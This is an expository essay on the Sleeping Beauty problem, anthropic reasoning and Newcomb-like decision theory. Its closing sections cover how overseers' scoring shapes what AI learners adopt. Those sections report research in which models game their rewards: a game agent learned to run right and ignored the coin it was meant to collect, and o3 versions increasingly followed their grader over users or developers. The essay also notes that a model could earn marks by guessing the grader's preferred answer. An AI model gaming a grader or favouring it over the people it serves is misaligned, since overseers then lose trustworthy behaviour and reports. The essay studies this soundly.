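Betting now is $10 better in each column. Two clones playing a prisoner's dilemma would face the same kind of table, and a causalist thinks each clone should confess. The bookie can turn Beauty's average loss into a certain one by selling her another bet on Sunday, which costs $65 and pays $140 if the coin lands tails. She then loses $5 whichever way it lands. Schwarz thinks she is right to accept, since refusing now would only make things worse given what she does on the other day. One reader objected that Beauty actually loses money, and that on Sunday, planning always to bet is clearly worse than planning never to bet. But two-boxers already face that kind of objection in Newcomb's problem and still favor taking both boxes.

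Yamada argues in *Beauty, Odds, and Credence* that causalist thirders may be unable to use Hitchcock's Dutch book against halfers. Halfers foreseeably lose money in it, but the loss comes from adding up bets on different days, and today's bet doesn't cause the others. In Newcomb's problem, causalists say that a foreseeable loss is irrelevant if the choice doesn't cause it. If they say the same here, they can't hold the loss against halfers. Someone who rejects CDT still can, and could even advise thirders to become causalists because it would save them money, but would have to regard the thirders' success as the lucky result of a mistaken theory.

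Causalists have a partial answer. If Beauty chose on Sunday which beliefs and decision theory to use during the week, that choice would cause all her later winnings, so even a causalist has reason to choose a combination that does well. Conitzer's theorem shows that being a causalist thirder is a good choice for additive games. But this argument evaluates whole policies from Sunday's point of view, and a causalist who evaluates individual acts won't accept it as a test of what to do or believe on Monday.

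Yamada prefers double-halfers who count all of the week's losses. They pay 67 cents for a ticket on tails when every ticket counts, and 50 cents if they know it is Monday and that nobody will offer another ticket on Tuesday. Causalist thirders pay the same prices.

### Rejecting CDT to save 1/2

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, a paper by an Oxford physicist, uses Briggs's result to argue for 1/2. If CDT is the wrong theory for Sleeping Beauty and EDT is the right one, then halfers bet well and thirders fall for a Dutch book. Zhang gives three reasons for rejecting CDT here:

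- Causalists usually hold fixed things that have already happened, such as the prediction in Newcomb's problem. But if it is Monday, Beauty's choice on Tuesday is still to come, and both camps think Monday is more likely than Tuesday.
- In Hitchcock's book, a causalist halfer who expects to accept the waking bet at her other waking thinks she will lose about $5 on average whether or not she accepts it now. A rational person wouldn't want to face such a choice, so she should refuse to take part in the experiment at all.
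- If Beauty woke 100 times after tails, her choices would be more likely to vary, which seems to suit CDT. But a causalist halfer who kept accepting the bet would lose far more money.

We can reject CDT without having any opinion about the coin, so the premise doesn't simply assume that the answer is 1/2. But the second and third arguments for it rely on losses to people who combine CDT with a credence of 1/2. A causalist thirder refuses the waking bets and avoids these losses, so she can treat them as a reason to give up 1/2. Hitchcock's Dutch book shows at most that something is wrong with the combination, and Zhang needs a separate reason to blame CDT.

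The first argument is meant to provide one, but causalists won't accept it, because CDT also holds fixed future events that the present act can't influence. Beauty's bet on Monday can't influence her choice on Tuesday, because she will have forgotten the bet by then. Even if she gave up CDT, she wouldn't have to adopt EDT, which has its own Dutch book in Conitzer's coloured rooms. And someone who already found the case for 1/3 convincing could instead conclude from Briggs's result that EDT is wrong.

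Zhang also defends 1/2 without relying on decision theory. Suppose a game pays $1 for heads and $2 for tails. Over many plays, about a third of the winnings will come from heads, but that doesn't make the probability of heads 1/3. Zhang thinks thirders make this mistake when they count wakings. Thirders will reply that Beauty is trying to work out which of three wakings she is having, not counting prizes. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano argues that if we describe the problem correctly, the thirder's answer fits the standard rules for updating beliefs, which is why thirders escape these Dutch books. If either argument succeeds, it will settle what Beauty should believe before she bets.

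### Choosing without a credence

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) asks only what Beauty should do. His theory starts from a few principles about decisions and never assigns a probability to heads on waking. Beauty treats her choices at different wakings as linked because she knows that the same reasoning produces all of them. She can then directly use the calculation at the start of this section. When every ticket counts, always buying gains an average of 1 − 1.5c, so she pays up to 67 cents. When only Monday's ticket counts, she pays up to 50 cents.

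The linking makes Armstrong's theory more like EDT than CDT, though he says it has different foundations. He describes it as the anthropic version of FDT and of updateless decision theory, which recommends following the plan that looked best before any evidence came in. Someone who chose this way would press Left in Conitzer's game with three wakings and refuse the bets in white and black rooms, since those bets lose an average of $3 as judged on Sunday.

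The theory's advice depends on exactly what people want, and Armstrong shows that this includes whether they are selfish or care about one another. Suppose a coin toss creates one person on heads and two on tails, and each may buy a ticket that costs c and pays $1 on tails. If they want to maximise the group's total winnings, they should pay up to 67 cents, as in the case where every ticket counts. If they want to maximise the average per person, tails is worth only 1 − c to them instead of 2(1 − c), and they should pay up to 50 cents. An observer who saw only the prices might take the first group for thirders and the second for halfers, even though they differ only in what they care about.

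Halfers and thirders can both accept these calculations without giving up their beliefs. A causalist who judges each act separately has less reason to accept the linking, although a causalist thirder will pay the same prices for the tickets. Armstrong's approach works only if there is something to decide. If Beauty wakes with no bets to make and wonders how likely it is that the coin landed heads, his theory doesn't give her an answer.

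## Scoring anthropic beliefs by accuracy, growth and counts of observers

Beauty's bets depend on her decision theory as well as her credence, so we can't use her winnings to judge whether the credence is right. We could score the credence directly, as meteorologists do with weather forecasts. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 90% chance gets an error of 0.01, and one who gave it 60% gets 0.16. If it stays dry, their errors are 0.81 and 0.36.

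### Two ways to add up the errors

Let x be Beauty's credence in heads whenever she wakes. After heads, she wakes once, with an error of (1 − x)². After tails, she wakes twice, with an error of x² each time. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, compare two ways of combining these errors. We can add up the errors in each experiment:

Expected total = ½(1 − x)² + ½ · 2x²

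The slope of this expression is 3x − 1, so it is smallest when x is 1/3. Or we can take the average error in each experiment:

Expected average = ½(1 − x)² + ½x²

The slope is now 2x − 1, and the best credence is 1/2.

| | Credence of 1/3 | Credence of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total error | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| Expected average error | 0.278 | 0.250 |

Halfers and thirders can both accept these figures, which assume only that the coin is fair. Statisticians prefer "strictly proper" scoring rules, under which people always expect to do best by reporting exactly what they believe. Squaring the errors is one such rule. If we didn't square them, a forecaster who thought rain was 80% likely would expect to do best by saying 100%. *Sleeping Beauty: An Accuracy-Based Approach*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows that every strictly proper rule gives 1/3 when the errors are totalled and 1/2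 when they are averaged. So the two camps can agree about how to measure an error and still disagree about how much the extra waking should count.

### Which errors should matter to Beauty

Kierland and Monton give a reason for each method. Beauty might want all her opinions to be accurate, and after tails she has two of them. Or she might care only about her current opinion. Since she doesn't know which waking this is, they suggest that the average error is her best estimate of that opinion's error. They find neither reason conclusive and think both goals are permissible.

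The reason for averaging is weaker than it looks, though. To estimate the error of her present opinion, Beauty has to decide how likely it is that her present waking follows heads. The average gives heads a weight of 1/2, which is the halfer's answer. A thirder who cared only about her present opinion would calculate ⅓(1 − x)² + ⅔x², which is smallest when x = 1/3. A halfer can reply that the weights are the chances of a fair coin, not credences, but halfers and thirders disagree about whether Beauty should still use those chances once she is awake.

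Kierland and Monton are less even-handed about a case in which God tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, creates a perfect duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate Earth. They think she should average here, and keep a credence of 1/2, because other people's mistakes aren't her concern. (If each woman were going to suffer pain in proportion to her error, they add, a kind Beauty would have a moral reason to prefer 1/3.)

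Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, argues that Beauty should average the errors whether the other waking is hers or a duplicate's, because what it is rational for someone to believe now can't depend on which past and future people are that same person. This is a good objection to adding up only Beauty's own errors. But a thirder could add up the errors of everyone Beauty might be, including duplicates, and get 1/3 in both cases.

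Builes also compares the two methods to two views about welfare. Suppose one world contains three people with welfare levels of 10, 20 and 30, and another contains two people at 25. The first has the higher total and the second the higher average. A selfish person who didn't know which inhabitant they would be would choose the second. However, this person compares the worlds one at a time, whereas Beauty is trying to tell which one she is in.

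Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends averaging with a teleportation story. A machine will scan Fred, destroy his body and recreate him on one moon if a coin lands heads, or on two moons if it lands tails. If Fred minimises the total error, he will wake up with a credence of 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, someone who was unsure whether people constantly split into copies, as they do on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, would grow more and more confident that they do, without learning anything relevant. Schwarz thinks this is wrong, but admits that he can't use expected accuracy to prove it, because the dispute is about how to calculate expected accuracy.

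Schwarz appeals instead to the principle that ideally rational people who know they are rational don't expect their credences to drift in a particular direction. Winkler gives an exception to a broader version of this principle. A town sounds a siren at 7:00 if snow has closed the school. A man without a clock wakes up early and thinks the school is 50% likely to close. As time passes without a siren, he becomes less confident, so he can foresee that his credence will be lower at 6:59, perhaps 1/3. Schwarz could answer that someone who has lost track of time isn't in ideal circumstances, but Beauty isn't in ideal circumstances either.

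Schwarz also accepts that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. He still recommends 1/2, because he thinks her belief should depend on both her present evidence and what she believed on Sunday. He suspects this explains much of the disagreement between the two camps. If so, a better way of measuring errors won't end the disagreement.

Averaging also requires a decision about which wakings to include. Schwarz includes every waking at which Beauty forms her beliefs directly from Sunday's. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, shows that the answer then depends on a detail that philosophers had treated as unimportant:

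| When the researchers erase Beauty's memory | Best credence in heads |
|---|---|
| On Monday night, but only after tails | 1/2 |
| On Monday night, however the coin landed | 1/3 |
| After every waking | 3/7 |

If the researchers erase Beauty's memory on Monday night even after heads, she wakes on Wednesday with only her beliefs from Sunday. Monday then gets half of the weight for heads, or 1/4, the same as each of the two tails wakings. Yet what she remembers on Wednesday seems irrelevant to what she should believe on Monday.

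Ackermans suggests averaging errors only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, which gives 1/2 in all three versions. But the answer becomes 1/3 if Beauty has a lucid dream each morning before the researchers wake her or leave her asleep. It becomes about 0.42 if she follows Lewis in raising her credence in heads when she learns that it is Monday, and also counts the errors she will make after learning this. Adding up the errors gives 1/3 in every version. Ackermans thinks this is what Beauty should do on Sunday, because she is as likely to have the heads waking as to have both tails wakings, and each waking lasts equally long. This is a good argument if she wants to spend as little time as possible in error, but a halfer who wants every coin toss to count equally still has a reason to average the errors instead.

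### Stakes that compound

*The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (Abramowitz, 2025) returns to bets, but Beauty now stakes a fraction of her wealth at each waking and tries to make it grow as fast as possible over many experiments, rather than to maximize her total winnings. These aims can conflict. Suppose a bet increases your wealth by 50% if a coin lands heads and reduces it by 40% if it lands tails. You gain 5% on average, but after one head and one tail you have 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what you started with. If you keep staking everything on this bet, you will almost certainly end up poor.

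At each waking, Beauty can stake a fraction b of her wealth on tails at even odds. She doesn't know how much she has, so she always stakes the same fraction. Heads multiplies her wealth by (1 − b), and tails multiplies it by (1 + b) twice. In a long series, about half of the tosses land heads, so she should maximise

(1 − b)(1 + b)²

which is largest when b is 1/3. One head and one tail then multiply her wealth by 2/3 × 16/9 = 32/27, a gain of about 18.5%.

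Gamblers who want their wealth to grow use the Kelly criterion. For a single bet at even odds with a probability p of winning, the recommended stake is p − (1 − p) of one's wealth. A stake of 1/3 corresponds to p = 2/3, so Abramowitz infers that Beauty implicitly gives tails a probability of 2/3 and heads 1/3, which is the thirder position.

If Beauty bets only once per experiment, on Sunday, one head and one tail multiply her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b) = 1 − b². Her best stake is then zero, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2. Halfers and thirders agree about Sunday, so this case doesn't count against Abramowitz. If Beauty instead bets whenever she wakes but the researchers count only Monday's bet, her best stake is again zero. A causalist thirder will choose that stake while still giving heads a probability of 1/3, just as she pays 50 cents for a ticket when only Monday's ticket counts,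 so anyone who inferred her credence from her stake would mistake her for a halfer.

A halfer can therefore accept Abramowitz's assumptions about what Beauty wants and when her bets pay out, and agree that she should stake a third of her wealth, because the calculation doesn't use her credence on waking. The halfer need not infer her credence from that stake, because the Kelly formula is for a bet that happens once whichever way the coin lands. As with the tickets on tails, whether Beauty stakes a third depends on whether her decision theory tells her to count both tails bets.

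Abramowitz also objects to Hitchcock's Dutch book, in which Beauty accepts bets of $15 and $10 without considering how much money she has. A Beauty who cares about growth would refuse them. Abramowitz offers a replacement that guarantees a loss for a halfer who accepts any single bet that she expects to make her wealth grow. Sunday's bet doubles her money after tails and takes slightly more than a third of it after heads. Each waking bet adds half to her money after heads and takes slightly less than a third after tails. Suppose she starts with $900. After heads, Sunday's bet leaves her with just under $600, and her one waking bet raises that to just under $900. After tails, Sunday's bet gives her $1,800, and her two waking bets reduce that to about $1,200 and then about $800.

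The halfer accepts the waking bet because 1.5 × 2/3 is 1, and the "slightly less" raises the product just above 1. A thirder counts the tails result twice, gets 1.5 × (2/3)² = 2/3, and refuses. Abramowitz proves that no such set of bets can exploit a thirder, but a halfer who accounts for both tails bets gets the same product and also refuses.

### From wakings to observers

The arithmetic is the same when many people share a belief as when one person has it at many wakings. Bostrom and Ćirković attack SIA with a case called the "presumptuous philosopher". In 2100, physicists have narrowed the fundamental theories of the universe to two, T1 and T2, and have no theoretical reason to prefer either. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers if T1 is true, and a trillion times as many if T2 is. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to find out which is right when a philosopher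 tells them not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely.

The philosopher is applying SIA. Under SSA, the two theories remain equally likely, assuming that all observers belong to the reference class and nobody knows their own place among them. Suppose everyone has the same credence y in T1, and let N₁ and N₂ be the number of observers if T1 or T2 is true. The expected total error is

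½N₁(1 − y)² + ½N₂y²

which is smallest when y = N₁ ÷ (N₁ + N₂). With one observer and two observers, this is Beauty's 1/3. With the physicists' numbers, it is about one in a trillion, as SIA recommends. If we average the errors within each possible universe first, N₁ and N₂ drop out and the best credence is 1/2, as SSA recommends.

SIA and SSA each score badly on the measure that favors the other. If everybody in both possible universes follows SIA, everybody in the larger one will be nearly certain of the truth, and everybody in the smaller one, about one observer in a trillion, will be nearly certain of a falsehood. The average error per universe is then about 0.5, compared with 0.25 if everybody follows SSA. But the total error across all observers is about 250 billion times as large under SSA as under SIA.

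We can't choose between SIA and SSA by asking which way of counting is fairer, because each way of counting is equivalent to one of the rules. Counting every possible observer equally means weighting each universe by its population, as SIA does, while counting every universe equally means dividing each universe's weight among its inhabitants, as SSA does. Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, concludes that the different theories of anthropic probability answer different questions. That may be so, but the physicists would still need to know which question to ask before deciding whether to pay for the experiment.

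Bostrom and Ćirković regard the philosopher's advice as close to a refutation of SIA. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, the physicist Ken Olum accepts the advice if the theories were about equally likely beforehand, but suggests that perhaps they weren't. If a stranger offers to repay your dollar tomorrow with ten, you may think there is a small chance that he will, but the more he promises, the less you should believe him. Similarly, we might think a universe less likely in proportion to its size, which would cancel out the philosopher's argument. Bostrom and Ćirković reply that cosmologists don't consider a theory less likely because it implies a large universe.

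They describe a second case, in which the universe is the same size on both theories but observers are a trillion times denser on T4 than on T3. The physicists offer the philosopher a bet that pays him $1,000 if an experiment favours T4 and costs him $10,000 if it favours T3. He accepts and loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, so he still thinks T3 has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and he accepts the same bet again.

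The philosopher looks foolish, but Bostrom and Ćirković chose to describe a universe where he is wrong. If we count each possible universe once, accepting the first bet loses an average of $4,500. If we instead count every philosopher who might exist, and a similar one makes the bet in every civilisation, about a trillion win $1,000 for each one who loses $10,000. Evidence can also change his mind, since a second result in favour of T3 would leave him undecided and a third would make him nearly certain of T3.

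Infinite universes make SIA harder to accept. If T2 implied infinitely many observers, any credence in T1 above zero would give an infinite total error if T2 were true, so everyone would have to be certain of T2. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković counts this among the more bizarre consequences of SIA. Builes describes a related case from Hannes Leitgeb, in which a quantum event determines whether the universe expands forever or repeats its history endlessly. Leitgeb argues that thirders should be certain that history repeats itself, even if that outcome was very unlikely.

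The same problem arises even with a rule that never mentions how many observers there are. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal considers asking only how likely it is that somebody, somewhere, has exactly your memories. If your memories are so detailed that they would be unlikely to occur even in the largest universe, this probability is proportional to the number of observers who might have had them, so the philosopher's odds are the same.

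Someone can still answer 1/3 in Beauty's case and agree with the physicists by treating Beauty's own wakings differently from other people. Kierland and Monton allow this, since they think Beauty may add up her own errors but should ignore a duplicate's. Builes thinks this is perhaps the best way for thirders to avoid conclusions like Leitgeb's, though they must then say that personal identity affects what is rational to believe.

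### What happens in the long run

Long-run frequencies don't settle the matter either, since heads accounts for a third of Beauty's wakings but half of her experiments. Winkler thinks it seems more natural to count wakings if we ask Beauty whether it is Tuesday, because this question is about the waking and not directly about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, which is the share of all wakings that fall on a Tuesday. Lewis's answer of 1/4 is also a frequency, because it is the average share of Tuesdays among the wakings in each experiment. That share is zero after heads and half after tails.

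*Sleeping Beauty: An Accuracy-Based Approach* considers a Beauty who goes through the experiment many times without ever knowing which week it is. Her best credence in heads is still 1/3 if we add up all her errors, and still 1/2 if we average them within each experiment and then across experiments. But if we average over all the wakings in the whole series, the best credence depends on the number of experiments. It is 1/2 for one experiment and 5/12 for two, and it approaches 1/3 as the number grows. This is because the total number of wakings in a long series varies little relative to its size, so dividing by it has almost no effect on which credence is best. A halfer who averages in this way will therefore come to agree with thirders about a long series, but not about a single experiment.

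A long series also makes the presumptuous philosopher more reasonable. *How to Select Observers* (2020) distinguishes between asking which of two theories is true of everything and asking which of two regions we live in, if each theory is true of one region. If both regions exist, far more observers live where T2 holds, and a follower of SSA should expect to be among them. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) likewise finds that the philosopher's conclusion may be reasonable, depending on the setup. But in Bostrom's version only one theory is true, so the series would have to include universes that don't exist. A follower of SIA gives the possible inhabitants of those universes the same weight as actual observers, while a follower of SSA can ask why people who never existed should affect the odds.

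## How an overseer's way of scoring decides which theory is learned

Philosophers can leave a disagreement about how to measure success unresolved, but someone who trains a machine by rewarding it can't, because the machine will learn from whatever scores it gets. Suppose a program goes through the Sleeping Beauty experiment thousands of times, reports a credence in heads at each waking, and adjusts it to reduce its squared error. If the trainer scores every waking, the program settles at about 1/3. If the trainer scores one randomly chosen waking from each experiment, the program settles at about 1/2. The scoring has this effect even if the trainer has no opinion about the problem and doesn't know that anyone disagrees about it.

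In Newcomb's problem, what a machine learns also depends on what the trainer can see and what the predictor responds to.

### Whether the overseer sees the money

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that chooses whatever it expects to earn the highest score from an overseer. After the agent acts, the overseer sees the act and perhaps some of its results, estimates how well things have turned out, and gives the agent that estimate as its score. The agent makes only one decision and already has a model of the world, so the question of how it learns doesn't arise yet.

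This arrangement involves two decision theories, because the overseer needs one to calculate the score and the agent needs one to pursue it. Let a be the act, o what the overseer observes, U the utility of the outcome and r the score. The expression do(a), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that something outside the situation sets the act to a and leaves everything that came before it unchanged. The overseer can then calculate the score in two ways:

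EDT overseer: r = E(U | a, o)

CDT overseer: r = E(U | do(a), o)

Likewise, an agent that follows EDT maximises E(r | a), and one that follows CDT maximises E(r | do(a)).

Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem with a 90% reliable predictor, and the overseer scores it afterwards by counting the money it won. The overseer's own decision theory then makes no difference, because she can see the winnings and doesn't need to infer anything from the act. The agent's theory determines its choice, so a causalist agent takes both boxes and an evidentialist agent takes one, just as they would if nobody were scoring them.

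Now suppose somebody quietly spends the winnings on the agent's goals, and the overseer sees only how many boxes the agent took. An evidentialist overseer gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. A causalist overseer who was 50% confident that the opaque box was full gives 500,000 for one and 501,000 for two. Both kinds of agent will choose the act with the higher score, because the score now depends only on the act. The overseer's theory therefore wins whenever the two conflict:

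| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent, EDT overseer | Two-box | One-box |
| EDT agent, CDT overseer | One-box | Two-box |

In the second case, once the agent has taken one box, the causalist overseer agrees with the evidentialist that it probably contains a million dollars and that $900,000 is the best estimate of the agent's winnings. She only denies that the agent should have chosen by that figure. If she gives the score she believes to be accurate, she will encourage one-boxing, so to encourage two-boxing she has to give one-boxers a score she thinks is too low. She could reply that a score meant to guide choices needn't also be the best estimate of the winnings, but an evidentialist overseer can use the same number for both.

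In the first case, both overseers give the same score to every agent, but this doesn't settle what the agent should do. Oesterheld points out that designers who want to leave the question to the overseer should have her score the agent before she learns anything new about the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow down learning. If she uses both the act and its results, the designers need to make sure that she and the agent follow the same theory.

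All of this assumes that the agent is trying to get a high score, which isn't true of every machine trained with rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level and learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. They also tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, after teaching each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often, so the assumption may fit some language models better as training continues.

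### Learning from one's own winnings

Reward learning seems at first to favour EDT. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that simple learners in simulated versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The paper suggests looking to CDT for other techniques if that behaviour is undesirable.

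In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain what an agent needs to learn under each theory. They draw Newcomb's problem as a diagram that includes the player's decision rule as well as her act. The rule influences both the act and the prediction, which together determine her winnings. An evidentialist treats the act as evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction. A causalist imagines setting the act from outside, which cuts its link to the rule, so the act is no longer evidence about the rule or the prediction. A follower of FDT imagines changing the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction.

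An evidentialist can therefore learn what she needs by watching similar players and recording what they choose and win. A causalist needs an experiment that assigns acts to players at random, in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. For a version of CDT that chooses whole decision rules, the experiment would have to assign rules instead. FDT requires knowing what would have happened if every copy of a program had worked differently, and MacDermott and colleagues say nobody knows how to find this out by observation and experiment, even in principle.

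But watching other players can mislead a learner. If only some people have the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, the records will show that smokers get cancer more often, although smoking does no harm. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) shows that a learner can infer causal effects from the observed frequencies if it could carry out the same policy as the agent it is watching. If it couldn't, for example because the other agent can see something it can't, the frequencies may mislead it.

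A machine that learns from its own choices can also run the causalist's experiment without anyone intending it to. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners that estimate the value of each act from past rewards, usually choose the best-looking act, and sometimes try another. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how likely the learner is to take one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. He fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the learner's chance of one-boxing. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5:

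| Learner's chance of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more in each row, so the learner does it more and more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the learner's average falls towards 5, though it could have had 10 by always taking one box. When a learner that nearly always takes one box happens to take two, the predictor can't predict this and has usually filled the box. The learner's occasional experiments therefore work like the random assignments that a causalist wants.

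The paper's main theorem is more general. It covers any learner that eventually chooses only the acts it rates highest, and whose estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on. Such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, which means that every act it chooses is at least as good as the alternatives, given that it has that policy. In this game, always taking two boxes is ratifiable, and always taking one isn't. Schwarz's version of CDT imposes a similar condition on choices. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a learner that nearly always chooses the act it rates highest will never do that.

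The learner could still end up one-boxing if the setup changed in either of two ways. If it stopped experimenting early, it might continue to take one box because it never found out what two-boxing would have earned. Or the predictor might foresee each act, including the experiments. If he were usually right, the learner would win more by taking one box and would learn to do so. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because someone who has a program's source code may know the odds it uses without being able to predict each choice.

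A designer can also change what the learner assigns values to. Bell and colleagues note that in most earlier work, the learner assigned values to whole policies, or to whatever else it was choosing between, and ended up with the option that did best by evidential standards. Like Sjölander's policy-maker, who compares whole decision theories, such a learner compares always taking one box with always taking two. It finds that always taking one box earns twice as much. A designer who chooses a learning algorithm for its speed may therefore also be choosing whether to score acts or policies.

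### Teaching a language model to defect

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a similar way and then asked it about decision theory. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

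For each of 32 prompts, the researchers collected groups of 16 answers and scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. They then trained the model to give answers above the group's average more often and those below it less often. If half of the answers in a group cooperate, each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages −1/15 of a point, while each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 16/15. The training therefore favours defection, even though a model that always cooperates averages 1 point and one that always defects averages 0.

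The model learned to defect, as Bell and colleagues' theory would lead us to expect. More surprisingly, its answers to questions about decision theory also changed. When the researchers asked which decision theory was correct, it chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before. When they asked whether it was irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself, it answered yes in none of 20 attempts before the training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

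Nobody had given the model an argument for CDT. Its average points fell during training, so the scores were not evidence that defectors did well in the game as the prompts described it. The training reinforced answers that scored above their group's average, and a group that all cooperates has no more of those than a group that all defects. Some readers argued that FDT would also recommend defecting under those rules. If so, CDT was not the only theory that could explain the model's scores, and the model moved towards it partly because people associate defection with CDT.

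One participant in the discussion suggested rewarding the copies for their total points instead. The total would be 2 if both cooperated, 1 if only one did, and 0 if neither did. Cooperating adds a point whatever the other copy does, so CDT recommends it too. Another participant expected this kind of training to push models towards EDT or FDT anyway, because people usually use those theories to defend cooperation with a copy. The researchers haven't tested this. They also caution that their set-up was deliberately simple and that they don't know how large the effect would be when training commercial models.

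### Separating skill from opinion

The researchers measured some of these changes with questions developed from a 2024 dataset by Oesterheld and others. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, the present version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. Of the total, 407 test a model's capabilities and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 measure its attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing, and have no agreed answer.

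A question about what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem has a correct answer, and an evidentialist can give it as easily as a causalist. Some of the capability questions are less simple. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses DTBench to measure how similar two models are, quotes one in which Alice is about to play the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and might buy a sleep mask to wear. An evidentialist could have a reason to buy one, just as she would pay not to look in Wells's Viewcomb. The paper also quotes an attitude question about whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Here the model has to give its own view, which can match EDT, CDT, both or neither.

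According to *Every Major LLM is a 1 Box Smoking Thirder*, the main finding from 2024 was that models that did better on the capability questions and on general tests of ability were more likely to favour one-boxing. Models have improved a lot since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, whereas random guessing would get about 40%. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, each chose FDT all 100 times.

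Less formal tests gave similar results. In June 2025, jacktlab's *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* quoted four models that all took one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1 Box Smoking Thirder* put Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty to seven models in early 2026, and all seven took one box and gave a credence of 1/3. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on language models' decision theories, collected 5,760 answers, of which about 84% supported EDT. Its models got 94% of the questions about EDT right but only 49% of those about CDT, so some may have rejected CDT because they misunderstood it. Such misunderstanding can't explain the preferences of a model that gets 98% of the capability questions right.

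One way to try to settle the dispute is to side with the models that do best on the capability questions, which causalists and evidentialists can both accept as a fair test. Those models tend to reject CDT. A causalist can reply that many of them learned from similar writing, some of it by people who favour one-boxing, so their agreement isn't much like agreement among independent experts. Kimi's training supports this reply, because it shows that a model's opinion can change while its understanding stays almost the same. The training moved 24 of Kimi's attitude answers from EDT to CDT and only 2 the other way, but had at most an extremely weak effect on its answers to the capability questions.

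### Marking opinions right or wrong

Cooper and colleagues leave the attitude questions out of their index. Suppose a company included them in training and marked "one-box" as correct. The grader would see only the act, like Oesterheld's overseer who never sees the money, so a model trying to get high marks would adopt the grader's theory, whatever its own theory was. It could also get full marks by guessing which answer the grader wanted.

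Even a grader who was sure EDT or FDT was correct might reward the wrong answer. *Every Major LLM is a 1 Box Smoking Thirder* asked the models whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing then averages $990.99 (0.99 × $1,001) and two-boxing $1,010.01 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001). EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking both boxes. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing, but Grok still took one box, even though it calculated roughly the same averages as DeepSeek. The post calls Grok's answer more principled, but none of the three theories supports it at that level of accuracy. A model that had learned to say "one-box" whenever a predictor was mentioned would give the same answer.

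Other attitude questions measure more than one opinion at once. Emery Cooper, who checked the capability questions, gives an example in which a programmer, Alice, asks an AI assistant whether her machine-learning program will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more like a causalist than an evidentialist, and the question is whether it must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT could also say no, if they thought Alice didn't care about the difference or the assistant had no duty to mention it. A grader who marked "no" wrong to discourage CDT would also teach the assistant to give more warnings.

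## What can be checked when there is no answer key

A company that marks "one-box" as correct must have got that answer from somewhere, perhaps from a method it trusts, such as comparing the winnings of past players. It could defend that method by saying that it gives right answers in other cases, but it would then have to explain how it knows those answers are right.

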